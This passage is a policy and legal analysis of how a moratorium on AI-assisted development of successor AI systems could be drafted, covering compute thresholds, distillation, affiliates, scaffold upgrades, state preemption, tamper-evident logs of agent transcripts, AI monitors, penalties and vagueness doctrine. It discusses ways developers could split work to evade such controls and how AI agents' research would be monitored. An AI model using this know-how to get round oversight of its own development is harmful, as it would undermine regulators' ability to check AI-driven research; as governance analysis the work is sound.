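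What this wording covers also depends on when the agent writes. Safdar and Saadeldin's agent recorded its reasons, the planned change and the budget before each experiment, then added the result afterwards. The first part was a plan when the agent wrote it but a record of past work by the end of the week. Entries made in advance are the most useful to inspectors, because a laboratory can't adjust them to fit the result. But an exemption for past work would not cover them, or the registrations that a testing exemption needs. It also would not allow AI to draft operating manuals, recommendations after an accident, or the safety plans that the House draft would require from large developers.

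If the exemption covered documents required by law, the report's status would depend on what regulators asked for. If they did not require reports on small training runs, the agent could not legally write it. If they required a report on every run, the whole document might become exempt, including the recommendation, and the next agent could then read it. Laboratories might welcome broad reporting duties for this reason. To prevent this, the law could exempt only the required contents, and only for delivery to the regulator and storage for inspection.

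Even with that fix, this wording would stop a lot of useful writing that no law requires, such as laboratory notebooks, handover notes and instructions for users of open models. Small developers would be affected most, because documentation laws tend to apply to the largest laboratories. A start-up could need permission to have an agent write up an experiment when a frontier laboratory would not.

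Under the third wording, the agent could write the full report, including its recommendation, as long as no AI system read it. The next agent would have to plan without it, or a person would have to read it and decide what to try. Of the three wordings, only this one stops the next agent from basing its plan on the previous agent's findings.

A person could still pass findings from one agent to another. Wang's single-failure records averaged 296 tokens, or roughly 220 words, which someone could retype into a prompt in a few minutes. The law could forbid copying or paraphrasing a report for an agent, but it could hardly forbid a researcher from using what she had learned by reading it. This gap may be acceptable, since a person would have read the report, and agents could learn from each other only as fast as people could read.

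Taken literally, though, "no AI system" would block a lot of useful work. Laboratories could no longer use AI monitors to check their agents' transcripts, and inspectors could not use the AI they would need to search millions of log entries. A developer could not publish a safety report, because anyone's chatbot might read it and a future model might train on it. An agent repairing a crashed job over several sessions would start each one with no record of what it had already tried. The ban would also last indefinitely unless the law set an end date, such as the end of the moratorium.

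A rule against AI reading restricted documents would be easier to enforce than a rule against training AI on them, because access logs can show which files an agent opened. To help enforce the rule on training, the law could require every restricted document to contain a unique string of characters, which an inspector could search for in the training data. But the string would disappear if someone paraphrased the document. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* suggests that an inspector might also find evidence inside the model, but the training it describes involved tens of thousands of documents on one subject. A few reports mixed into trillions of tokens would be much harder to detect.

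A workable exemption would let AI write and keep any record of a laboratory's work, whether or not another law requires that record. It would restrict the use of these records in building a successor system. Agents that design or train a successor could not read the records or learn from them without permission. Monitors, inspectors' tools and agents doing exempt repairs could read what they needed. Instruction and memory files would count as part of the scaffold, so the exemption would not cover them.

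The statute should also provide that writing a decision in a document does not exempt the decision. In the example, the agent could lawfully record the three scores, but choosing 3 units for a successor's next run would be restricted development, whether the agent launched the run itself or wrote the choice in a report for a person to carry out.

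## Covering divided work, smaller models and upgrades without training

A law that applies to one company, one model or one training run leaves gaps, because developers spread the work across many of each. For example, if a law forbade an AI agent to choose the learning rate for a successor's next training run, the developer could often still get the same help. Its agent could work out the answer on a model below the compute threshold, or a contractor's agent could work it out abroad.

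### Adding up compute

Take a threshold of $10^{25}$ operations, like the one in the Sanders–Casar bill. A laboratory uses $8 \times 10^{24}$ operations to train a base model and $3 \times 10^{24}$ on reinforcement learning afterwards. Neither stage reaches the threshold, but together they pass it:

$$8 \times 10^{24} + 3 \times 10^{24} = 1.1 \times 10^{25}$$

The law therefore covers the model only if it adds together the compute used in each stage. The definition must also specify which operations count. The attempts that a model makes during reinforcement learning can use most of that stage's compute. If they used two-thirds of that compute here, and the law counted only the operations that change the weights, the total would be $9 \times 10^{24}$ and the law would not cover the model. The law should count the attempts, along with any synthetic data that the developer generates for training.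 It should exclude evaluation, because a developer near the limit could otherwise stay under it by testing less.

California's SB 53, a transparency law for frontier developers that took effect in January 2026, sets a threshold of $10^{26}$ operations that includes later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications the developer applies to an earlier model. The main definition in the U.S. Senate bill S. 2938 covers a system "trained using" more than $10^{26}$ operations. A court might well count all these stages together under that wording, but a developer could argue against it.

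The House's *FRONTIER Act* (Obernolte, 2026), a bill on safety at the largest developers, follows California but counts "substantial modification" instead of material modification. Elsewhere, the bill defines a substantial modification as a significant change in how a developer deploys a model, such as adding a feature. Months of extra training before release might not meet that definition, so a developer could argue that this training counts only if it is fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. A drafter can avoid the dispute by counting "all training, under any name".

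The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its cumulative training compute passes $10^{25}$ operations. The act's recitals count compute used for fine-tuning and synthetic data generation before deployment toward that total. European Commission guidelines from July 2025 also treat anything a provider does to a model after its large pre-training run starts, or has others do on its behalf, as work on the same model. A provider therefore can't keep a model under the threshold by giving each stage a new name.

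The guidelines treat changes by other companies differently. A company that modifies someone else's model generally becomes the provider of the modified version if it uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original. If a second company did the reinforcement learning in the example, it would use 37.5% of the original compute and become a provider. If it used $2.5 \times 10^{24}$ operations instead, that would be only 31%, and it would not meet the test even though the total would still be $1.05 \times 10^{25}$. A chain of companies could also avoid the test. If three companies in turn each added 30% of the compute already used on the model, they would multiply the total by $1.3^3 \approx 2.2$ without any of them exceeding a third.

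| Law or bill | Threshold | Later training | Model distilled from a covered one |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | More than $10^{26}$ operations | Added when the developer applies it | No separate rule |
| New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025 | More than $10^{26}$ operations and $100 million of compute | No rule for adding stages | Covered if its compute cost more than $5 million |
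| EU AI Act and guidelines | More than $10^{25}$ operations | Added; an outside company that uses more than a third of the original compute generally becomes a provider | Compute used to generate training data counts |
| FRONTIER Act | More than $10^{26}$ operations | Added when the developer applies it to an earlier model | No separate rule |

Simply adding up all the training a model has received would be too strict, because a hospital that fine-tuned an open model already above the threshold would come under the law with its first operation. The EU's one-third test protects the hospital, and a moratorium could do so with a fixed allowance. The law would count all training since the first run to decide whether a model is covered, but exempt anyone who adds less than, say, $10^{23}$ operations. Fine-tuning a 70-billion-parameter model on 100 million tokens takes about $4 \times 10^{19}$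 operations, far below that limit. Companies that work together on a model would have to share one allowance.

A moratorium should not copy the research exemption in the EU AI Act. Article 2 excludes research, testing and development on AI systems and models before a company places them on the market or puts them into service. Putting a system into service includes a developer's own use of it in the EU, which narrows the exemption. But the exemption would still cover most of the work that a moratorium on AI-assisted development is meant to restrict, because agents do that work before the successor model is released.

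### Experiments on small models and distillation

Adding up a model's training stages does not help when the important work happens on other models. An agent might run 500 experiments of $10^{22}$ operations each and find a recipe that cuts the compute needed for a given score by 20%. The laboratory could then use $8 \times 10^{24}$ operations to train a model that would otherwise have needed $10^{25}$. Each experiment uses a thousandth of the threshold compute, and the final training run is also below the threshold.

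The law could add the compute used in the experiments to the successor's total, which would bring it to $1.3 \times 10^{25}$. That would work for one laboratory and one model, but the same recipe may go into ten models, and a company that bought the recipe would have no experiments to add. A better rule would restrict the use of the recipe. Regulating all model development at any company that has ever passed the threshold would deal with most cases. The law should also restrict such a company from using recipes found by other companies' agents, because a start-up could otherwise run agents on small models all year and sell the recipes they found to a frontier laboratory.

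Because algorithms keep becoming more efficient, the threshold must also be able to fall. Under the FRONTIER Act, the regulator must consider these efficiency gains when reviewing the threshold, but may only raise it.

Developers can use distillation to transfer a covered model's abilities to a model far below the limit. The New York legislature's June 2025 version of the RAISE Act covered a smaller model trained on a frontier model's outputs to have similar or equivalent capabilities, if the smaller model's compute cost more than $5 million. Amendments have since brought the act closer to California's law, so the 2025 text is the better source for a drafter who wants this clause.

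The $5 million minimum is much too high for a moratorium. If a leading chip of 2023 costs $2 an hour to rent, $5 million buys 2.5 million chip-hours, or about $3.6 \times 10^{24}$ operations. A student model trained with $5 \times 10^{23}$ operations would cost about $700,000, so it would fall outside the clause, yet it could still be good enough to run experiments. The condition about similar capabilities is more useful because it excludes models such as a small spam filter trained on a large model's labels. For a moratorium, the relevant capabilities would be programming and experimental design, and the clause would have no minimum cost for covered developers.

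Other companies can also distill a model by buying its outputs and training their own model on them. A firm that has never trained a large model could, for example, buy millions of worked research problems from a frontier model. The law would need to cover anyone who trains on more than a set volume of a covered system's outputs, and require the seller to report customers who appear to be buying outputs for training. The thresholds for coverage and reporting would both have to be high, since many businesses buy large volumes of text for ordinary reasons.

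### Contractors, affiliates and companies without revenue

The FRONTIER Act counts affiliates' revenue and spending toward a developer's size. It does not add their compute to the developer's own, so a company counts as a frontier developer only if it has itself trained a frontier model or started to. A group could therefore put its research agents in a sister company that trains only small models.

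The bill defines an affiliate as an entity that controls another, or is controlled by it, "through an intermediary". Read literally, this excludes a subsidiary that the developer owns directly. California's law avoids the problem by covering both direct and indirect control. A court would probably correct such an obvious drafting error in a reporting law, but judges tend to read criminal laws more narrowly.

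Ownership is also easy to rearrange. If the law attributed work only to companies in which a laboratory owns more than 50%, the laboratory could form a joint venture and keep 49%. Control should include contractual rights, such as a right to choose the research or receive the results. The discussion draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Obernolte and Trahan, 2026), from which the FRONTIER Act came, usefully defines a developer as someone who determines the objectives of training and "performs or directs" it. A laboratory that tells a contractor what to train would be the developer under that definition, even if it never operated the chips itself.

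The law needs an explicit rule for foreign affiliates, because American courts presume that a federal statute applies only within the United States unless Congress clearly says otherwise. Congress could make an American laboratory responsible for restricted work by any company the laboratory controls, wherever the work takes place. Congress could not easily regulate an independent foreign company, but it could prohibit American laboratories from commissioning restricted work from one.

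A size test based on revenue can miss a large developer that sells nothing. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the discussion draft adds a revenue requirement for frontier developers, compared with the state laws. The threshold is $50 million in the previous year. The FRONTIER Act drops this requirement for the basic category but keeps a version for large frontier developers, which must publish safety frameworks. To fall into that category, a company must have more than $50 million in revenue and have spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years. A laboratory that had raised $5 billion from investors and spent $3 billion of it on training, but had not yet released a product, would not qualify. A moratorium should therefore measure size by spending or compute alone. A spending test would also count payments to contractors.

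### Upgrades without training

Upgrades that leave a model's weights alone can be large. If a model solves 30% of a set of hard programming problems on each attempt, and a test can recognise a correct answer, giving it ten independent attempts raises the success rate to

$$1 - 0.7^{10} \approx 97\%$$

A model tends to repeat its mistakes, so real attempts are not independent and the gain would be smaller. But a scaffold that runs the attempts, tests them and feeds back the errors can still turn a model that programs poorly into a useful programmer, and that improvement would not count under any rule based on training compute.

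The discussion draft defines an AI model as a set of weights, which leaves out the scaffold. The FRONTIER Act comes closer to covering scaffold upgrades, since a substantial modification can include a new feature that calls for a fresh assessment of catastrophic risk. However, the definition concerns how a developer deploys a model, and deployment means making it available to third parties. A laboratory could therefore give its internal research agents a much better scaffold without making a substantial modification. The September summary by Sanders and Casar included systems that someone "can easily" modify, which would have covered some of these upgrades, but only for systems close to superintelligence.

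A moratorium needs to define a successor system as the whole system people use, including its weights, scaffold and tools. The definition should cover upgrades to existing systems as well as new systems, whatever their size and whoever owns them. Otherwise, a laboratory could run the same weights in a new scaffold and say it had not built a successor.

"More capable" then has to mean that the whole system does better on the same tasks. The comparison should hold the cost of each task constant, because almost any system does better with more attempts, and a customer who pays for more attempts has not developed anything. But a test at one low budget could miss an important upgrade. An old scaffold might stop improving after ten attempts while a new one keeps improving up to a thousand, so the two might look the same at $1 a task and very different at $100. Evaluators should therefore test both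 systems at several budgets, up to the largest that the developer uses in its own research.

This definition would cover much ordinary software. Thousands of companies build products around other companies' models, and many use agents to write the code. A two-person company that improves its coding assistant should not need a license just because a frontier laboratory might buy the assistant. The restriction could apply only when a covered developer uses an AI-designed scaffold in its model development, or hires someone to build one. The laboratory would then need permission to adopt the assistant, but the two-person company could keep improving it without a license.

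### The Dickey-Wicker Amendment

American stem-cell research shows how much a ban on one step can still allow. In 1996 Congress barred the federal health department from funding "research in which a human embryo or embryos are destroyed". Congress has renewed this budget condition, known as the Dickey-Wicker Amendment, every year since.

In 1998 scientists at the University of Wisconsin used private money to derive stem cells from human embryos. Deriving them destroys the embryo, but the cells can then multiply in a laboratory for years. The health department's general counsel, Harriet Rabb, concluded in January 1999 that the government could fund research on such cells. She reasoned that the cells were not embryos and that the federal project itself would not destroy any embryos.

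President George W. Bush kept that reading but limited its effect. In August 2001 he allowed funding only for cell lines that already existed, so that federal money would not encourage anyone to destroy more embryos. President Barack Obama removed the limit in 2009, and two researchers who worked with adult stem cells sued. A district judge temporarily blocked the funding in August 2010. He held that research on the cells necessarily depends on destroying embryos, so using the cells and destroying the embryos could not count as separate research.

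The appeals court disagreed by two votes to one in *Sherley v. Sebelius* (2011). The majority found the wording ambiguous and the government's reading reasonable. It observed that "are destroyed" is in the present tense, which suggests Congress did not mean to include past destruction. Congress had also renewed the same words year after year, knowing how officials applied them. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that deriving the cells and studying them were parts of the same research.

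A moratorium on "development in which an AI system designs a training run" would have the same weakness. A contractor's agent could design the run in March, and the laboratory's engineers could carry it out in April without using AI. The laboratory could then argue that no AI system had designed anything in its own project. That argument might fail, but a drafter should not rely on that. A drafter also cannot expect the regulator to close the gap later by reading the words broadly. The 2011 court deferred to the government's reading of an ambiguous law, but the Supreme Court ended that general practice in 2024, and judges now decide for themselves what such a law means.

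To close the gap, the law would have to cover development that uses the results of restricted work, no matter who did that work. Without a cutoff date, this would stop nearly all model development, because laboratories have already used AI to produce much of their code, data and training recipes. Bush's approach would solve that problem by letting developers keep using results that existed on a certain day, but requiring permission to use AI-produced results from after it. Developers would then have a strong reason to have their agents find as many recipes as possible before the cutoff. Legislators could shorten this rush by setting the cutoff at the day the bill is introduced, as they sometimes do with tax changes.

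Published results from independent foreign laboratories are a harder case, but a national moratorium should probably let an American developer use them if it did not commission, fund or help to produce them. Under a ban, foreign rivals could use methods that Americans could read about but not apply, and inspectors would have to trace the origin of every idea. Allowing the results does, however, let foreign agents do some of the research that the law forbids at home. An international agreement could be stricter.

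### A clause against avoidance

Drafters will not foresee every way to divide the work, so a moratorium could also forbid arrangements meant to avoid it. US banking law has a similar rule. Banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, and splitting a payment into smaller ones to evade the report is an offence.

In 1994 the Supreme Court held that, to convict someone under that rule, prosecutors had to prove the person knew it was illegal to split the payments. It overturned the conviction of Waldemar Ratzlaf, who owed a casino $160,000 and had gone from bank to bank buying cheques for just under $10,000 each. Congress removed that requirement within months. A moratorium should state from the start whether the government must prove that a developer knew an arrangement was unlawful, or only that the developer intended it to keep work below a limit.

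Intent to avoid the law is harder to prove against a laboratory than against someone carrying bags of cash. Laboratories had good engineering reasons to separate pre-training from reinforcement learning, and were already testing ideas on small models, long before anyone proposed a moratorium. A clause against avoidance would therefore do little about either practice, so the law needs separate rules for adding compute and for using the results of experiments.

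The clause would be more useful against sudden changes. If a laboratory moved its research agents to a 49% joint venture a month after the law passed, and bought back everything they found, the timing and the contract would be good evidence that it meant to avoid the law. The clause should apply when avoidance is one of the main purposes, because a company can nearly always give another reason, such as cheaper electricity. The simplest remedy is to treat the work as if the laboratory had never divided it. An honest laboratory that lost such a case would have to follow the ordinary rules, but would not automatically face a penalty.

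### Limits on state laws

A state may try to pass its own moratorium before Congress acts. In November 2026, Democrats won both chambers of Congress and gained full control of six more state governments. Lau, Frame and colleagues think that states may move faster (*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). But federal law can override, or preempt, state law.

The Great American AI Act draft would bar states for three years from enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. It defines development as what a developer does before deployment, including setting objectives, training or fine-tuning a model, and deciding whether it is safe enough to deploy. The draft has no compute threshold, so the bar would cover state laws on small models as well as large ones. States could still enforce laws of general application and regulate how people use models after deployment.

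The draft would probably preempt a state moratorium on AI-assisted development. The state could argue that it was regulating the use of a deployed model, such as Sol, which the draft allows states to do. The developer would reply that a rule against using Sol to train Luna specifically regulates the development of Luna. The developer has the better argument, since the draft's stated purpose is to preempt state rules aimed at model development. A state law on scaffolds would have a better chance of surviving, because the draft's definitions of a model and its development concern weights.

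According to Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, Trahan's office said the draft would federalize the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. Public Citizen, a consumer group, called it a "disastrous proposal". Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns for stricter rules on technology companies, said it "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling", as quoted in Gizmodo's *New Bipartisan Legislation Takes a Big Step Forward in Restricting State Regulation*. Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade group, defends a single national standard, arguing that differing definitions create uncertainty and cost small companies the most. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, objects to even a temporary freeze, saying "three years is a lifetime in AI", according to Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States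 Take Lead on AI Regulation*.

The sponsors later split the draft into separate bills, and the FRONTIER Act would restrict states more narrowly. It would stop them from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. It would preserve generally applicable laws and rules for companies that deploy AI, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). A state ban on AI-assisted development does not clearly fall within any of the three areas, so it might survive. But the reporting and audit requirements needed to enforce the ban might not, which would leave the state with little means of checking compliance.

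On 19 November Trahan proposed letting states keep laws more protective than the federal one, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). She had not released the full text by the end of the month. Under her proposal, a state could probably enforce both its moratorium and the reporting rules that support it. A state drafter should still put the ban, the reporting duties and the audits in separate sections, so that each can survive if a court strikes down another.

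## Proof, penalties and the power to revise the definitions

A moratorium without reporting and audit duties would be very hard to enforce, because the developer holds nearly all the evidence of a breach. Suppose the law restricts AI contributions that save more than 5% of training compute. An AI agent finds a data filter that saves 6%, the developer uses it to train a successor without permission, and the project's records list an engineer as the filter's author. An investigator would have to show that the law covers the developer, that an AI agent produced the filter, that the developer used it to train the successor, and that the saving exceeded the limit. A criminal charge would also require proof of what the people responsible knew.

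| What the investigator must show | Useful records | Who holds them | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The law covers the developer | Chip purchases, cloud bills, electricity use | Developer and its suppliers | Several companies may share the work |
| An agent produced the filter | Agent transcripts, code history | Developer | Staff can edit or delete them |
| The successor used it | Training settings, data inventories | Developer | An engineer may have rewritten the filter by hand |
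| The saving exceeded 5% | Small-model comparisons | Developer, if it ran any | The developer may choose not to measure |
| The people responsible knew | Project approvals, messages | Developer | Conversations leave no record |

### Records that a developer cannot quietly change

Records of chip use are the hardest to falsify because suppliers keep their own copies. Code history is easier to falsify. Version-control software, which tracks changes to shared code, stores a name with each change, but the name comes from the engineer's own settings. Coding agents often add a line crediting themselves, which an engineer can delete.

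The best evidence that an agent found the filter would be a transcript of what the agent read, wrote and ran. Anthropic's monitors already search such transcripts for misbehaviour. If 30,000 agents each produced a million tokens a day, at about four bytes a token, a year of transcripts would take up 44 terabytes. Renting that much storage costs roughly $900 a month. Federal prosecutors usually have five years to bring charges, so developers should have to keep transcripts for at least that long.

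To prevent developers from editing their logs later, the law could require them to file a daily hash of the logs with the regulator. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and changing even one character gives a completely different code. An inspector could recalculate the hash two years later to check whether anyone had altered the logs, and the regulator would never have to store the developer's secrets.

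An inspector could compare the logs with chip use to test whether they were complete to begin with, which a hash can't show. If a model normally produces 50 million tokens per chip per day, 30 billion tokens logged in a day should have taken about 600 chips. If the billing records show 1,800, the developer would have to explain the other 1,200. Small gaps would be weak evidence of missing logs, because efficiency varies with the task.

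Several of the bills would require less useful records. Hawley's bill would make developers disclose on request materials such as code, training data, weights and architecture, according to LegisTrack. These describe the finished model and would rarely reveal who designed the filter. The AI Kill Switch Act would require incident reports and preserved forensic records, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026). But a laboratory can break a moratorium without causing an incident. The data-center moratorium would grant the most suitable powers. LegisLetter's *S. 4214* lists subpoenas, written questions and inspections, and the Secretary of Energy could also make future permits depend on compliance.

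### Who could check them

METR's assessment of Anthropic showed that a laboratory can open its internal data to outsiders, but METR was invited in and could not publish everything it found. The auditors that Khanna wants inside every frontier laboratory could compare logs with chip use every week and sit in on project approvals. They may come to share a company's outlook if they spend years there, so the agency should rotate them. Auditors who visited only twice a year would be more detached, but they would depend on the records the laboratory had kept.

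The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's testing center within the Commerce Department, could add technical expertise. Under the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, it could ask developers how much AI work goes unreviewed and how they arrived at that figure, according to the Office of Rep. George Whitesides. That power would be tied to testing agreements between the government and companies, so a developer without an agreement might not have to answer. The bill would also have federal evaluators test whether a model can do AI research by itself. A good score would show that the laboratory could have used an agent to design the filter, but not that it did.

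California's SB 53 already requires large frontier developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. Chan and colleagues, who proposed the sabotage tests for reviewers, also suggest tracking how researchers spend their time and how much research money goes to machines rather than staff. An inspector could use these figures to decide where to look. If researchers reported spending half as much time on data filtering while the number of new filters doubled, agents would probably be doing more of the work than the code history recorded.

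Whistleblowers can describe conversations that left no record. SB 53 mainly protects employees whose job is to assess or manage serious safety risks, so an engineer who saw a colleague delete an agent's name might not qualify. A moratorium should protect anyone who reports a suspected breach, including contractors, and could offer rewards. The Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of what it collects in large cases.

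### Twenty years for recklessness

Under the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, certain company decision-makers, and individuals outside any company, could be sentenced to up to 20 years if they recklessly violate the law, according to Tom's Guide. Companies could lose their authorisation to operate and forfeit assets and intellectual property. Other people could be banned from the AI industry for ten years, The Standard reports. The bill also includes a "corporate death penalty", which would force a company to dissolve, cancel its charter and permanently stop doing business, according to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI*.

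The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act Release Summary* compares the prison term with existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. The comparison may suit someone who sets out to build a superintelligence, but it suits AI-assisted development less well. A manager who approves an AI agent's data filter may not know whether the law restricts it, whereas a person who builds a nuclear weapon knows what it is.

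The bill's wording makes this uncertainty worse. Early accounts differed on whether a "precursor" characteristic would bring a ban. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), a critical commentary in a libertarian magazine, quotes text showing that it would. The bill would bar anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying, even internally, a system with any one of six listed traits. The first is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. Reason argues that this would outlaw the leading laboratories' current systems, and cites the sponsors' own statement that existing models "can automate research to build smarter AI".

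The sponsors could reply that "automate" means automating the whole process, which no system yet does. Both readings are reasonable, and the choice between them determines whether the bill bans today's best models or none of them. The dispute may outlast the bill, because Casar now favors a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement in the next Congress and pointed to the existing text when an interviewer asked how such a ban would work.

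Severe penalties also make judges read unclear words narrowly. In *Yates v. United States* (2015), prosecutors had charged a fisherman who had undersized fish thrown overboard. They used a law that punishes destroying records or any "tangible object" to obstruct an investigation, with up to 20 years in prison. The Supreme Court held that a fish was not the kind of object the law meant, and the lead opinion mentioned the 20-year maximum as a reason for caution. A court might similarly decide that "automate" covers only complete automation. (The same law plainly covers records, so a laboratory that deletes agent logs to obstruct a federal investigation already risks that sentence.)

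Dissolving a company is hard to undo if the prosecution turns out to be wrong. In 2002 a jury convicted Arthur Andersen, an accounting firm with about 85,000 staff, over the shredding of documents about Enron, an energy company. The firm collapsed, and three years later the Supreme Court overturned the conviction because the judge had not properly told the jury that it could convict only if the firm knew it was doing wrong. Prosecutors may therefore avoid seeking dissolution at all. The penalty would also discourage whistleblowers, since AI company staff often own shares, and a report that led to dissolution would wipe out their savings and their colleagues' jobs.

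A moratorium would be easier to enforce if it punished classification mistakes mildly and specific, deliberate acts severely. Khanna's plan, which is more careful in this respect, would reportedly create criminal penalties for employees who disable safeguards, kill switches, logging or containment, and for those who knowingly deploy an unauthorised system (Stan, 2026, *'Civilizational extinction risk'*). An engineer who can't judge whether her project "greatly accelerates" research can still tell whether she is turning off a log.

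### Fair notice

The US Constitution's guarantee of due process requires a criminal law to give people fair notice of what it forbids and to keep police, prosecutors and juries from deciding for themselves what counts as a crime. Judges can refuse to enforce a law so vague that it fails either requirement.

In *Connally v. General Construction Co.* (1926), the Supreme Court struck down an Oklahoma law that required state contractors to pay at least "the current rate" of wages in the "locality". The Court found that people of ordinary intelligence would have to guess at the law's meaning, because rates varied from one employer to another and nobody could say how far a locality extended. In *Kolender v. Lawson* (1983), the Court struck down a California law that required people stopped on the street to show "credible and reliable" identification, because it left each police officer to decide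 what was good enough.

"Routine", like "current rate", has several meanings. If a prosecutor chose among them after seeing how well the successor performed, the law would give even less notice of what it prohibits.

"Materially" is easier to defend because securities law already allows up to 20 years in prison for lying about "material" facts, although the prosecution must prove that the defendant acted wilfully. A moratorium would not have the case law behind that statute, so it would have to specify what to compare against and how much of a difference counts as material.

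*Johnson v. United States* (2015) shows which vague terms courts are most likely to strike down. A federal law lengthened sentences for people with earlier convictions for crimes involving "a serious potential risk" of injury. Judges had to imagine a typical version of each crime and guess how dangerous it was, ignoring what the defendant had done. The Supreme Court struck down that clause but said it did not doubt laws that apply a standard such as "substantial risk" to real conduct. A limit on the filter's measured saving resembles the laws the court accepted. The act's definition of a precursor, a characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence, is closer to the clause the court struck down, although listing six traits makes it less vague.

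### What knowledge can save

Some vague wording can be enforced if the law requires proof that the defendant knew what he was doing. *Boyce Motor Lines v. United States* (1952) concerned a rule requiring trucks carrying explosives or other dangerous goods to avoid tunnels and crowded roads "so far as practicable". One of the company's trucks had exploded in the Holland Tunnel and injured about 60 people. The Supreme Court let the case proceed because the prosecution would have to prove that a safer, practicable route existed and that the company either knew of it or had wilfully failed to look for one.

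A similar clause for the filter could punish someone who uses an agent's contribution in a successor "knowing that its measured saving exceeds 5%". The comparison results and a signed approval would prove most of the case. Recklessness usually requires only that a person consciously ignored a substantial and unjustifiable risk. That standard would cover a manager who read a preliminary estimate of 8%, cancelled the full test and used the filter anyway.

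Neither requirement helps if a word has no settled meaning, because nobody can know that work is not "routine" when experts disagree about what routine work is. A knowledge requirement would also tempt laboratories to stop measuring savings. Courts treat people who deliberately avoid learning a fact as if they knew it, but that requires proof that the avoidance was deliberate. It would be simpler to require a small-model comparison for any change that might qualify, and to fine developers who skip it.

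Measurement error also affects what can be proved. If the comparison shows a saving of 5.5%, with a standard error of one percentage point, the chance that the true saving exceeds a 5% limit is about 69%, assuming no other information. That could be enough in a civil court, where the standard is "more likely than not", but it falls well short of proof beyond reasonable doubt. To be 95% sure that the saving exceeded the limit, a prosecutor would need a measured saving of about 6.7%. The law could therefore set the limit at 5% for civil fines and 10% for criminal charges.

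The higher standard of proof also limits the use of presumptions. If a developer failed to keep separate records, a regulator deciding on a license could treat all its work as restricted, but a criminal court could not convict on that basis because the prosecution must prove every element of the offence. For criminal cases, the law should instead make deliberately failing to keep the records a separate offence.

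### Who may change the definitions

Definitions fixed in the statute give the clearest notice, and a future administration can't weaken them without Congress. But a 5% limit might cover too little once agents produce hundreds of small gains a month, and a compute threshold catches fewer capable systems as algorithms improve. An agency can respond faster. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, for instance, allows an agency to change the compute threshold every year. But an administration that opposed the moratorium could use the same power to exempt nearly everyone.

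Congress can no longer leave a term vague and rely on courts to accept the agency's reasonable reading. Courts did so under *Chevron* (1984), which the Supreme Court overruled in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). In that case, a federal agency had made some herring boat owners pay for the observers who sailed with them, at an estimated cost of up to $710 a day. The law allowed the agency to require observers but did not say who would pay in that fishery. A drafter who wants evaluators inside AI laboratories should therefore state who pays for them.

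Under *Loper Bright*, Congress can still expressly authorise an agency to define a term. If a moratorium simply exempted "routine support", and the regulator announced that tuning a kernel was not routine, a judge could disagree and throw out the announcement. If the statute said that "routine support means the tasks that the regulator lists by rule", the judge would mainly ask whether the list stayed within the limits Congress had set and whether the regulator had explained its choices.

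Without clear powers, officials may stretch older laws. Lieu's office claims that the Commerce Department "had to awkwardly use an export law" to shut down two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, over their hacking abilities. Since *Loper Bright*, courts have less reason to accept such readings.

Congress must still give the agency some guidance, especially when people can go to prison for breaking its rules. Drug law offers a precedent. In 1984 Congress let the Attorney General ban new drugs for up to 18 months when necessary to avoid "an imminent hazard to the public safety". In *Touby v. United States* (1991), a couple convicted of making a designer drug argued that only Congress could create the crime. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the power because Congress had set out what the Attorney General must consider.

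A moratorium could combine the two approaches. The statute would fix the forbidden conduct and the penalties, and let the regulator move the 5% limit anywhere between 2% and 10%. Urgent changes would lapse after a year unless the regulator had consulted the public and made them permanent. Any stricter definition should apply only to work done after its publication, and developers should have enough notice to pause projects or apply for licenses.

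### Licenses, rulings and safe harbors

Requiring a license makes a breach much easier to prove. If every covered developer needed one before using an agent to post-train a successor, an investigator would have to show only that the agent did the work and that the developer had no license, without arguing about what counts as a material advance. But the developer could describe the post-training as repair, which might be exempt, or write its application so broadly that one license covered everything. The license should therefore name the agent, the successor and the permitted tasks, and expire when the project ends.

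In an advance ruling, the regulator tells a developer whether a planned project is restricted. The ruling protects the developer as long as the developer's description of the project was complete and true. Rulings make it safer to label work honestly, since an engineer who is unsure about a filter can ask before using it. They may also help the law survive a vagueness challenge. In *Village of Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982), which upheld a licensing rule for shops selling drug paraphernalia, the Supreme Court noted that businesses can sometimes clarify a rule by asking officials.

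Companies may be reluctant to ask in advance whether their work is allowed. The Justice Department offers opinions to companies worried about breaking the law against bribing foreign officials. It must answer within 30 days, and a favorable opinion creates a presumption that the conduct is lawful. Since 1980 it has issued only about 60 opinions, probably in part because few companies want to describe a doubtful deal to the people who might prosecute them. An office with no role in prosecutions should answer AI developers' questions. It should also publish its rulings, with technical secrets removed, so that small companies can rely on them too.

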